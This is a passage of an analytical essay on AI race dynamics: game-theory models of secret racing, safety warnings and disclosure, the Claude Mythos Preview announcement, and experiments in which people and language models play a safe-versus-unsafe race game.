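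Between the cutoffs, each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Both would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. One way to sustain pacing is for each company to pace as long as it sees the other doing so, and to race forever after any breach. Faster safety progress also helps by lowering both cutoffs, since a company that keeps pace with safety then gives up less growth.

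### A lag before capabilities become visible

A company can break this arrangement in secret if rivals see a model only when it is released. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. During the lag, the company can race internally while its released products still appear to keep pace with safety.

In one example, full-speed development raises a company's profits at 60% a year and lowers its rival's at 50% a year. Safety advances at half the maximum speed of capability, and companies discount future profits at 15% a year. The cutoffs are disaster rates of 5% and 30% a year. At a disaster rate of 10% a year, pacing forever is worth 10 years of current profit, while an open race is worth 6.7 years.

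With a one-year lag, a company that starts racing in secret releases its first faster model a year later. Its rival then starts racing too, but needs another year to bring the results to market. The cheating company's advantage grows during that year, after which it stays ahead permanently by the equivalent of six months of full-speed work. This raises the value of cheating to 8.4, still less than 10. With a two-year lag, the value rises to 10.4 and pacing breaks down. The break-even lag is 22 months, which allows a hidden lead of about 11 months of full-speed work.

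| Disaster rate per year | Value of an open race | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 12.5 | Pacing impossible |
| 7% | 8.3 | 9 months |
| 10% | 6.7 | 22 months |
| 20% | 4.0 | 6 years |
| 30% | 2.9 | Any lag |

Visibility therefore matters most when the danger is moderate. Companies that disagree about the disaster rate will also disagree about how much secrecy they can tolerate, and a company that puts the rate at 3% won't hold back at all.

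A leaderboard of released models doesn't shorten this lag, because rivals can already see those models on release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator such as METR, tracking unreleased systems from inside a company, could shorten or remove the lag. Rivals would need to learn the evaluator's findings, but the findings wouldn't have to be public.

The example probably understates the problem in one respect. In the model, hidden capabilities bring no benefit until deployment. A real company can use an unreleased AI system to speed up its own research, which makes secret racing more rewarding.

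### How a visible gap changes behaviour

In both models, a company that falls behind keeps competing for as long as development is profitable. Older research on patent races found that a follower may instead give up. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) study two firms competing for a patent, both of which would lose money if neither dropped out. If the follower can never overtake, even a tiny lead decides the race. The leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable whatever its rival does. The follower foresees this and drops out at the start.

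If firms see each other's research effort only after a lag, a follower stays in the race because it can catch up before the leader responds. As the lag shrinks to zero, the outcome approaches one where a tiny lead ends the competition. Faster information reduces competition here by discouraging the weaker firm, without requiring restraint from either side.

The size of the gap also affects how hard firms work. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), Harris and Vickers found that the eventual winner often behaves as though it had no rival. Their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) added technological luck and found that the leader worked harder than the follower, and that effort rose as the gap closed. If AI developers behave the same way, publishing a wide gap would slow the race and publishing a near tie would speed it up.

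Falling behind probably doesn't discourage the leading AI developers much, because the lead changes hands every few months and a company in second place can still earn a great deal. The near ties on Epoch's index therefore look more like the case in which developers increase their effort. Patent-race models don't include disasters, so they can't show whether that extra effort makes one more likely.

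In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, catching up can make a very hostile follower more careful, because a state can choose between the most powerful version of a technology it can build and a weaker version it understands better. In one example from the full paper, a version at the limit of a state's knowledge carries an 11% risk of disaster, and a version one step below the limit carries 1%. A follower has to work at its limit to have any chance of winning. Once it has caught up, it can deploy something just as powerful at the lower risk.

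A follower that gambles can also make the leader less careful, because the leader may deploy early to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. The states in this model always know each other's level of knowledge, so the model shows how they react to a known gap, but not whether hiding the gap would be safer.

A visible pause can also leave the leader exposed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. When the states are nearly level, racing is the better choice unless they think a loss of control would be very harmful. In some cases with a wider gap, the leader pauses because it fears disaster, and the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, when one side stops at the ceiling,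 its rival stops too, because it would not want to continue alone. Seeing a competitor pause restrains a rival only if the rival has that preference.

### When competitors share know-how

A company gives rivals far more by publishing its methods than by publishing a score. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) analyses an ideal case in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. The model covers the period from when AI automates the engineering of AI systems to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to use for capability research. A laboratory that reaches the end of this period earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three.

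Gan measures a laboratory's caution by the smallest reduction in cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) for which it would accept a month's delay. In the baseline, a racing laboratory requires a reduction of 0.083, while the three laboratories acting together would require only 0.0025. The racing laboratory requires more because delay lowers its chance of winning the prize and because it counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds.

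Immediate sharing removes both causes. No laboratory can get ahead, so speed no longer helps it win. All three laboratories also work from the same findings, so each one's research makes all of their systems more dangerous, including its own. The laboratories then slow to the pace they would have chosen together.

| Situation in Gan's baseline | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
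| --- | --- | --- |
| Racing with private findings | 18 months | 75% |
| Private findings, prize unrelated to speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Joint choice, or immediate sharing of all findings | 69 months | 6% |

Publishing scores wouldn't have this effect. A laboratory with a public score can still win the prize by finishing first, and it still bears only part of the risk it creates. Gan makes a similar point about monitoring how much computing power goes to safety, which leaves the findings private.

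The benefit of sharing depends on laboratories sharing everything immediately. Gan notes that a delay before publication gives the discoverer a head start again, that private research restores the incentive to race, and that foreign rivals can read what domestic laboratories publish. Partial sharing might be worse than secrecy, since laboratories could build on each other's discoveries while still competing for the prize. The figures come from an illustrative scenario that assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, so they show the direction of the effect better than its size.

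The laboratories in Gan's model also choose what share of their computing power to spend on research once, for the whole period, so they can't reward a rival for slowing down. If one laboratory alone adopts the slow pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what a rule binding all three would achieve. Laboratories that could watch each other and respond might reduce the risk further.

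A leading developer can also trade know-how for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, a model from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The follower gets know-how that a published score can't provide, but the leader still needs a way to check that the follower is complying.

### Can a score show that a rival has stopped?

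A published score is most useful for pacing, where each company mainly needs to know how capable the other's systems are. Although a high score can reveal a breach, a low one doesn't prove compliance, because the company may not have submitted its best model for testing. Companies would also need to know where the safety threshold lies. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both can see it exactly, but a capability index doesn't measure progress in safety research.

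Published scores are much weaker evidence that a company has stopped. A rival has to infer the stop from the absence of better results, which could also mean that the company is halfway through a long training run. Suppose a racing company publishes an improved score every three months on average, at random intervals, and a company that has stopped publishes none. A rival that starts with a 10% belief that the company has stopped should raise it to 23% after three months of silence, 45% after six months and 86% after a year.

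Delays of about that length could be unhelpful. In the trust example, a one-year delay in news was short enough that companies were tempted to wait for each other, but too long for the company that stopped first to benefit. The example's timescale is arbitrary, so this is only a possibility, but it is a reason not to assume that every improvement in visibility will help.

Scores can also rise after a company stops training, because a different software setup can raise the same model's score, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. A rival that saw the rise could conclude that the company had resumed development and start racing again.

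Repeated tests of a company's best internal model would be much better evidence. A company that kept up with the recent trend on Epoch's index would gain about 3.5 points in three months, slightly more than the full width of the confidence interval for o3. So an evaluator with continuing access could begin to tell a stop from normal progress after about three months, if the company submitted its best model each time. Checking whether large training runs had ended could reveal a stop sooner.

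## Models in which a developer chooses what to disclose

The models discussed so far fix in advance what competitors can see. In practice, a developer that tests an unreleased AI system decides whether to disclose the result. Because published results are selected, a sensible rival will ask why a company published one result and what other companies are withholding.

The choice is hardest when the result shows a danger. If a laboratory finds that its model can break into widely used software, a public warning lets software companies protect themselves, but it also suggests to competitors that the laboratory has built a powerful model. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) works out when a laboratory would publish such a warning and how a rival would respond.

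### How a warning can speed up a rival

In Ding's worked example, a laboratory has just tested a new model, and 20% of such tests produce solid evidence of a dangerous capability. The laboratory may also be advanced, meaning it has passed a technical milestone that a rival could still match in time to compete. Of the laboratories with such evidence, 70% are advanced, compared with 10% of those without it.

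A laboratory with a finding can publish a warning or stay silent. Laboratories can't fake findings. The warning proves that the danger is real and gives defenders enough detail to act, for example by repairing flawed software. It contains no scores and nothing about how the model works. Preparing it takes work, because staff have to confirm the evidence and remove details that attackers could use. The cost of this work is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 12.

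The rival then either keeps to its planned schedule or brings forward its next research investment, a response that Ding calls pursuit. Pursuit adds 10 to the rival's payoff if the laboratory is advanced and nothing if it isn't. It also reduces the rival's payoff by 3, and by another 3 if the danger is confirmed, because hurried research then makes an accident more likely and the accident would hurt the rival too. After a warning, the rival therefore expects to gain from pursuit only if it puts the chance that the laboratory is advanced above 60%.

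Before any news, that chance is 22% and the rival keeps to its schedule. If the rival saw a positive finding picked at random, the chance would be 70% and the expected gain from pursuit would be 1. Proof of danger by itself makes the rival more cautious, so only what it infers about the laboratory's progress can make it hurry.

### Why advanced laboratories stay silent more often

The laboratory benefits from a warning through a lower risk of accident and any outside reward, such as a subsidy or good publicity. It weighs these gains against the cost of preparing the warning and the harm from pursuit. That harm is 3 for an advanced laboratory and 1 for any other, because an advanced laboratory has a valuable lead to protect.

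Suppose the return is 4. If the rival never responded to warnings, every laboratory with a cost below 4 would publish. Advanced laboratories would then issue 70% of warnings, enough to make the rival want to respond. If the rival always responded, advanced laboratories would publish only when their cost was below 1, and other laboratories only when theirs was below 3. The advanced laboratories' share of warnings would fall to 44%, too low to make responding worthwhile.

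The equilibrium lies between these extremes, and the rival pursues after 61% of warnings. Advanced laboratories publish 18% of their findings and the others publish 28%, so exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories. At that share, the rival gains nothing by pursuing more or less often. When publishing a warning would bring a loss of 3, an advanced laboratory stays silent while any other laboratory publishes, although the evidence of danger is the same.

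Ding also considers rivals whose costs of speeding up differ. Only those with low costs respond to a warning, so no rival has to choose at random.

In this example, most laboratories with a finding don't publish it, so silence is weak evidence. A rival or regulator that hears nothing from a laboratory should lower its estimate of the chance that the laboratory has a dangerous model from 20% to only 16%.

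### Why larger rewards can backfire

Ding assumes that the defenders' response to a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and that a rival's pursuit raises it by 4. A warning therefore lowers the chance overall if the rival pursues less than 75% of the time. Without any warnings, the chance of an accident is 3.6%. The table shows how it changes under different arrangements. Ding reports the results for voluntary reporting, and the results for compulsory reporting follow from the same formulas.

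| Arrangement | Findings that reach defenders | Pursuit after a public warning | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary warnings, no outside reward (return 0.75) | 4% | 11% | −0.020 |
| Voluntary warnings, return 2.475 | 13% | 38% | −0.039 |
| Voluntary warnings, return 4 | 21% | 61% | −0.024 |
| Voluntary warnings, return 7 | 38% | 100% | +0.077 |
| Return 4, with a confidential channel as well | 32% | 8% | −0.159 |
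| Compulsory publication of every finding | 100% | 100% | +0.200 |
| Compulsory confidential reports only | 100% | No public warnings | −0.400 |

Warnings lower the risk slightly at a return of 4 but raise it at a return of 7, where pursuit is certain. A larger reward leads to more warnings, but it also makes the rival more likely to respond to each one. If the rival did not become more likely to respond, the reward would draw warnings from so many advanced laboratories that the rival would gain by responding more often.

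A regulator could easily miss this. Until the return reaches 6.6, the advanced share of warnings stays at 60% however large the reward is. Someone who checked only the number and accuracy of warnings would see more of them, all true, and no sign that competition had intensified. (If rivals' costs differ, the advanced share rises a little with the reward.)

In this model, voluntary warnings always lower the risk when there is no outside reward. The laboratory spends resources preparing the warning and may lose ground to its rival, and it gains only a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. It would therefore issue a warning only if the defenders' work reduced the risk by more than the rival's likely response increased it. Few laboratories issue one, however, because they ignore the benefit to everyone else, so a modest reward, which takes the return to about 2.5, gives the best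 result for voluntary public warnings alone.

This guarantee holds only if the laboratory judges both risks correctly and shares in the harm. Ding notes that it could fail if a warning protected the laboratory's own customers while pursuit endangered other people. It also fails when publicity is part of the reward, and a company that announces a remarkable and dangerous model usually receives a lot of publicity.

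When rewards are low (a return of 1 or less), there is also an equilibrium in which no laboratory warns, because each expects its rival to treat a warning as proof of a breakthrough. Ding considers this equilibrium unstable because laboratories that aren't advanced have the most to gain from warning, so a rival should assume that an unexpected warning comes from one of them. Real companies may not follow this reasoning through.

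### Compulsory and confidential reports

When warnings are voluntary, the rival knows that advanced laboratories often stay silent, so it treats a warning as weaker evidence of progress, which restrains its response. If a law required laboratories to publish every positive finding, 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories and the rival would respond to all of them.

Whether that makes compulsory publication dangerous depends on how much defenders can lower the risk. In Ding's example, each published finding raises the risk by a net 1 point. If defenders could lower it by 5 points instead of 3, each finding would reduce the risk by 1 point even if pursuit were certain, and a law that covered every finding would reduce the overall risk by 0.2 points. Ding also warns that compulsory rules could change which tests laboratories run, because a company that must publish bad news has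 a reason not to look for it.

A confidential channel lets a laboratory warn defenders without alerting its rival. Ding assumes that the channel reaches fewer defenders, so a confidential report lowers the risk by 2 points instead of 3, which reduces the return from 4 to 3.75. An advanced laboratory will give up that 0.25 to avoid a larger expected loss from pursuit, so it will report confidentially if the rival responds to more than one public warning in twelve. Only other laboratories would then warn in public, and the rival would have nothing to pursue. The rival therefore responds to about 8% of public warnings, down from 61% without the channel.

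When laboratories can also report privately, the safety gain rises from 0.024 points to 0.159. About four-fifths of the new total comes from public warnings, which are safer because they now provoke far less pursuit, and the rest comes from the confidential reports. Two-thirds of the advanced laboratories that report still do so in public.

These results assume that confidential reports never leak. The example also has an equilibrium in which laboratories report only in confidence, which cuts the risk by 0.125 points. Compulsory confidential reports would cut it much more because they would cover every finding, if laboratories complied and kept testing. Actual arrangements for confidential reporting do not fit any of these cases neatly.

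### What the rival already knew

The results depend heavily on how strongly danger and commercial progress are correlated. If 90% of laboratories with a dangerous finding were advanced, instead of 70%, a return of 4 would be enough to make the rival certain to pursue, and voluntary warnings would raise the risk slightly. If the share were 60% or less, the rival would never respond. Warnings about skills that customers also pay for, such as finding flaws in code, are therefore more likely to provoke a race than warnings about dangers that reveal little about a model's commercial value.

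They also depend on the rival's ignorance. If the rival in Ding's example already knew whether the laboratory was advanced, a warning would help defenders without changing the rival's decision about whether to chase. The conflict between warning defenders and informing rivals is therefore mainly a problem for internal models, which competitors can't test for themselves.

### When news of a lead deters rivals

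In Ding's model, the rival speeds up because it can still catch the laboratory. Other economists have studied firms that announce progress in the hope that competitors will slow down or give up.

*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. Each firm constantly adjusts its research effort without seeing the other's progress. A firm that has made its first breakthrough can prove it without giving away the technology, as a company might by showing a working prototype.

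As in the older patent-race models, such news discourages a firm that has no breakthrough yet and makes a firm that has drawn level work harder. In one example calculated from Kocourek's equations for firms that know each other's position, the firm that is behind cuts its effort by about 30% and the firm that is level raises its effort by nearly half.

A firm therefore wants to reveal its breakthrough only if its rival is probably behind and likely to stay there. Kocourek finds that when research is hard, each firm reveals its first breakthrough immediately unless the other has already done so, and when research is easy, neither does. Research is hard in this sense if a firm with no competitor could expect to earn less than about 26% of the patent's value after research costs, and easy if it could expect more than about 35%. In between, each firm would rather let the other go first, because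 the first to reveal gives up information and gets none back, since the other then keeps its own breakthrough secret.

Kocourek has since taken up the same question with Kováč in a 2026 paper of the same title, which, according to Ding, identifies when news of progress discourages a rival from continuing. *Strategic disclosure in R&D races* (Shao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) adds that a milestone encourages rivals by showing that the goal is achievable, but also discourages them by showing that the leader is further ahead. According to Ding, the paper finds that firms disclose when the discouragement is stronger.

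A firm may stay silent just to keep rivals from learning that a goal is achievable. In Song and Zhao's *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2018), two firms don't know whether the first stage of a project can be solved, and each eventually quits if it sees no progress. A firm that solves the stage early discloses the solution and collects a reward, but one that solves it later keeps quiet, hoping its rival will decide the problem is impossible and leave. This suggests that publishing proof that a new AI method works could keep a developer's competitors in the race, even if it didn't reveal how the method works.

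Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, find that very large rewards for winning can lead firms to hide intermediate breakthroughs, which slows innovation overall. Their model is about discoveries that rivals could use, so it applies more to published methods than to capability scores.

Ding's result and the deterrence models differ in whether the lead still looks possible to overcome. Ding notes that if the laboratory's lead were insurmountable, news of it would discourage the rival, and advanced laboratories would then have more reason to publish than less advanced ones. *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (2024) uses models of two-stage races to make a similar prediction about drug companies, that a competitor's success can deter or encourage a firm depending on the competitor's strength.

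How an outsider should interpret a company's silence also depends on how secure leads look. If leads look safe, strong companies advertise them, so a silent company is probably behind. But a silent company may instead be hiding a lead if rivals look able to catch up. Rivals seem much more likely to look able to catch up among the leading AI developers, since none of them holds the lead for long.

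### The Claude Mythos Preview announcement

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 7 April, is a warning much like the one in Ding's model. It announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

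Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave access to eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others that maintain important software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. For many unrepaired flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, which can later prove what the company knew without revealing it now. The UK AI Security Institute also tested the model and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, reported a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps.

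The announcement differed from Ding's warning in several ways. Anthropic published benchmark results with it and said the model had the highest scores yet on various coding tasks, so competitors didn't have to infer the company's progress from the reported danger. Anthropic also attributed the hacking ability to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, which customers pay for. In Ding's terms, the finding was very closely linked to commercial progress.

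The partners included Google and Microsoft, which were both defenders and competitors, since they build AI models of their own. Many partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. Even a purely confidential warning to the companies that run the world's software would therefore have reached some of Anthropic's competitors.

The warning also had outside rewards for Anthropic, which gained wide publicity and planned to charge participants for the model once the credits ran out. Ding reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing" in an interview. Ding's guarantee that warnings reduce risk applies only to unrewarded warnings, so it does not cover one that also attracts customers, whether or not Altman's description was fair.

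Soon afterwards, on 14 April, OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model with fewer restrictions on security work (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). Willison (2026) described the model as apparently OpenAI's answer to Mythos. But OpenAI had started the access programme in February, and its announcement doesn't mention Anthropic. Wider access for defenders isn't pursuit in Ding's sense either, since it doesn't bring forward research on more capable models.

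OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's warning, looks more like an attempt to keep up with a competitor, but OpenAI almost certainly did most of the work on the model before Anthropic's announcement. The announcement could at most have changed the release date or shortened the final tests. OpenAI had also written on 14 April that it was preparing for more capable models over the next few months. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) noted that the release came a week after another Anthropic launch. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, noted that it came only six weeks after GPT-5.4 and attributed the pace to competition for business customers and a shift to frequent, smaller updates.

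Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relays the observation that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks, which suggests that Anthropic's lead was contestable. OpenAI may already have been close behind, so the announcement may have shown it that the two developers were nearly tied rather than that Anthropic was far ahead.

The public record is not enough to tell whether the warning made OpenAI hurry. That would require comparing OpenAI's plans from before 7 April with what it did next, and evidence of whether it moved staff or chips to a new project or cut any safety tests. Even a clear change of plan could have been a response to the benchmark scores, to Anthropic's other launch or to pressure from customers. Ding does not claim that the warning changed OpenAI's schedule, and offers OpenAI's later work on the Navier–Stokes problem in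 mathematics as a better-documented case of a developer reacting to news of a rival. If OpenAI began new research because of Mythos, the results would mostly have appeared in models released months later, when it had many other reasons to hurry.

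## Behavioural experiments: how people and AI models act when they see they are behind

Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done in April 2026 without Anthropic's announcement. Experimenters can, however, set up a small artificial race, control what the players know about each other and record every choice. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran such a race between pairs of people recruited online, with 338 participants in the main analysis.

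### A race with safe and unsafe moves

Each participant ran an imaginary company that competed with one other company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, worth 1 step, and an unsafe move, worth 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When the race ended, the player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned points in each round: 1 each if both played safe and 2 each if both played unsafe. If their moves differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player earned 0.6.

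Unsafe moves carried a risk of a setback that wiped out everything a player had earned in the race. The risk rose in proportion to the player's share of unsafe moves, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, if every move was unsafe. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback.

These rules make the first unsafe move very attractive. The table shows a player's average points in a nine-round race (the expected length) against a rival who always plays safe.

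| Player's moves | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One unsafe, eight safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| All unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

A player who makes a single unsafe move wins the whole prize instead of half of it, and even in the 90% group the move adds only a 10% risk of a setback. The rival who stays safe ends up with 8.6 points instead of 59. The game therefore resembles the race models without luck, in which even the smallest lead determines who wins.

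### How players responded to risk, rivals and position

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two questions. They asked whether a higher maximum risk would make people play safe more often, and whether people who generally accept more risk would play unsafe more often. The data supported neither idea. After the first round, players chose the unsafe move 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. The payoffs may partly explain this, since a single unsafe move was almost equally profitable in both groups. Players' choices among six gambles before the race didn't predict how they played.

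Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the early results, and it played unsafe 64% of the time. But 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference in unsafe play is no longer statistically significant.

The better-known findings come from exploratory analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han planned after these null results. The strongest finding is that players who had just played safe were more likely to play unsafe next if their rival had just played unsafe. Their log-odds of playing unsafe were 0.607 higher (standard error 0.192). For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either move, that corresponds to about a 65% chance of playing unsafe (95% confidence interval 56% to 73%).

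This estimate depends on the statistical model. In the preregistered type of analysis, which lets each pair have its own general tendency towards unsafe play, the coefficient falls to 0.282 (standard error 0.148) and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Part of the larger estimate may therefore reflect differences between pairs rather than players responding to their rivals.

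The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The coefficient for being a step further ahead is −0.296 (standard error 0.149, *p* = 0.048), but it applies only when both players have just played safe. Combining it with the other published coefficients gives the pattern in this table.

| Moves in the previous round | Odds of playing unsafe when one step behind, compared with level |
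| --- | --- |
| Both safe | 1.34 times as high |
| Only the rival unsafe | 1.08 times as high |
| Only the player unsafe | 0.84 times as high |
| Both unsafe | 0.81 times as high |

The published results give a confidence interval only for the first row, from 1.00 to 1.80. Excluding each player's first move shrinks the coefficient behind that row to −0.238, which is no longer significant (*p* = 0.113). A simpler model that averages over all four situations shows almost no relationship between position and unsafe play.

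Falling behind could still make people take more risks in this game. Unsafe moves put players ahead, so the leaders include many people who like playing unsafe, and this could hide a tendency for any given person to take more risks when behind. To separate the effect of position from that of preference, an experimenter would have to assign positions at random.

The rules also gave players who were far behind a reason to play unsafe other than catching up. Unlike real companies, losers couldn't suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of winning gained 1.4 points from each unsafe move at no risk.

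### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues put seven language models into the same two-player race and compared them with the human participants. They also measured which facts about the race best predicted each population's next move.

| Players | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Best predictor of the next move |
| --- | --- | --- |
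| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% | Maximum risk for two, rival's last move for one |

The models also played much more uniformly than people. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. The human participants showed all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of only two. Opus 5 played unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. GPT-5.4-nano came within two percentage points of the human average, but it barely reacted to its rival's last move, the factor that most influenced people.

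Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33% when last. Position made little difference for GPT-5.4-nano, which played unsafe 84% and 87% of the time. A sentence in the prompt describing the imaginary executive's appetite for risk had a far larger effect. Changing it from the most cautious version to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

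It's also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension mainly on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The game's results are a poor guide to how people or companies would behave, since they change with the model and with one line of the prompt. They would matter more directly if a developer let a model decide when to release a product.

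### Experiments that hid the standings

In the experiment with human players, each player saw their rival's last move, progress, earnings and accumulated risk after every round. In the experiment with language models, each model received the current state of the race and everyone's previous moves. Neither study included a version with hidden standings, so they show how players respond to a position they can see but don't measure the added effect of publication.

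Economists have compared how people perform with and without seeing a rival's score in contests unrelated to AI. Eriksson, Poulsen and Villeval (2009), in *Feedback and Incentives*, asked 208 students in Lyon to add up sets of four two-digit numbers for 20 minutes. In the tournament version, the student in each pair with more correct answers won €17 and the other got nothing. Some pairs saw no scores until the end, some saw each other's score once, halfway through, and some saw it continuously.

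| Tournament result | No feedback | Continuous feedback | *p*-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers per student | 80.3 | 76.3 | 0.19 |
| Mistakes per student | 9.6 | 12.2 | 0.005 |
| Share of the losing students' answers that were wrong | 12.5% | 20.4% | below 0.001 |

This experiment measures speed and care separately, which isn't possible in the AI race because the unsafe move there is both faster and riskier. Students who could see the score didn't submit more answers, but they made more mistakes, and the extra mistakes came mainly from those who were losing. The losing students almost never gave up, and the leaders did about as well as they did without feedback.

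Stress or distraction is a more likely cause of the extra mistakes than strategy, since a wrong answer earned nothing and did not help anyone win. Mistakes also increased when Eriksson and colleagues paid students only for their own correct answers, regardless of the other student's score. Seeing the score just once, halfway through, had no significant effect on mistakes. An occasional benchmark result is more like that single look than like a constantly changing display.

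The best comparison for deliberate risk-taking comes from finance. In *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2016) recruited 204 professionals, such as traders and fund managers, and put them in groups of six. In each of eight periods, participants divided a portfolio between a safe asset and a risky one with a higher average return. They could borrow to invest up to 200% of the portfolio in the risky asset. Some groups saw no rankings, while others saw an anonymous league table after every period that did not affect anyone's pay.

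Professionals put 88% of their portfolios into the risky asset without the ranking table and 104% with it. After adjustment for earlier returns, the difference was 18.9 percentage points (standard error 9.6), so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 38 points. The difference came mostly from the lower ranks. People in first place invested about 95% either way, while those in the bottom three places invested 29 to 32 points more when they could see the table than people in the same places who couldn't. In a third set of groups, where the top three shared all the money, people took only slightly more risk than those with the unpaid ranking.

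The same league table had no such effect on 432 students. In the journal version, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) expanded the sample to 657 professionals and again found that rankings made those who were behind take more risk, while students responded only when rank affected pay.

This is direct evidence that revealing a ranking can make people who are behind take more risk. However, the risky asset also paid more on average, so the extra risk was not reckless. The experiment also compared seeing a ranking with knowing nothing about competitors' results. Publishing a score for a released AI model is a much smaller change, because rivals can already test the model.

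In *Social Motives and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions*, Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues (2021) came closer to isolating the effect of publicity. They reused the earlier results for hidden and private rankings and added groups in which everyone knew that the experimenters would publicly name the winner or the loser. The prospect of a public announcement made students take more risk than a private ranking did, but it had little additional effect on professionals. For people who already care about their rank, privately learning that they are behind may be enough to make them take more risk. If AI executives resemble the professionals, publication would add little pressure through pride alone. The experiment had no customers or investors to react to the announcement, so it can't show how much financial pressure publication adds.

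### From players to AI companies

The AI-race game differs from real competition most in what players can learn from a rival's progress. A player who advances 1.5 steps must have made an unsafe move, so anyone who sees the rival's progress also sees how careful it was. A benchmark score doesn't show how careful a developer was. The experiment's strongest finding is that people tend to answer an unsafe move with one of their own. It therefore applies more directly to news that a rival has skipped its tests than to published scores.

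Another difference from the race models is that a setback in the game harms only the careless winner, which loses its earnings while the rival keeps its own. Shared harm might make players more cautious when they are behind, since catching up carelessly could ruin both sides. It might also make them less cautious, because a player who expects the rival to cause a disaster anyway has less to lose by taking risks.

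Some evidence suggests that people still chase rank when others would bear the loss. In *Delegated investment decisions and rankings* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2020), 805 finance professionals in an online experiment were each given a random place in a group of six. They then chose between a sure gain of $2.25 and a gamble with the same average value, which paid $9 three times in four and lost $18 otherwise. The sure gain was too small to move anyone up a place, while a winning gamble could lift a player by two. Those near the bottom took the gamble more often, and to a similar extent when investing the money of real clients who had agreed to cover any losses. Because places were assigned at random, the result doesn't reflect leaders and followers being different kinds of people. But everyone could see the ranking, so this experiment, too, tests the effect of position and not the effect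 of disclosing it.

Participants in the AI race experiment received £2 for taking part and a bonus of up to £5. With so little money involved, people may play more recklessly than they would with a company at stake, or less aggressively because losing hardly matters. The finance experiments paid professionals more, an average of €54 and up to €600 for 45 minutes, but this is still far less than a company would lose if it lost a market.

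Companies also make decisions differently from individuals. A board, lawyers and a safety team can slow down a manager who wants to catch up, while investors can push for more speed. Individuals differ too. Students and finance professionals responded differently to rankings, so online volunteers may react less to them than people who have built careers on winning. Nobody has run the AI race experiment with executives or researchers from AI companies.

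### The missing experiment

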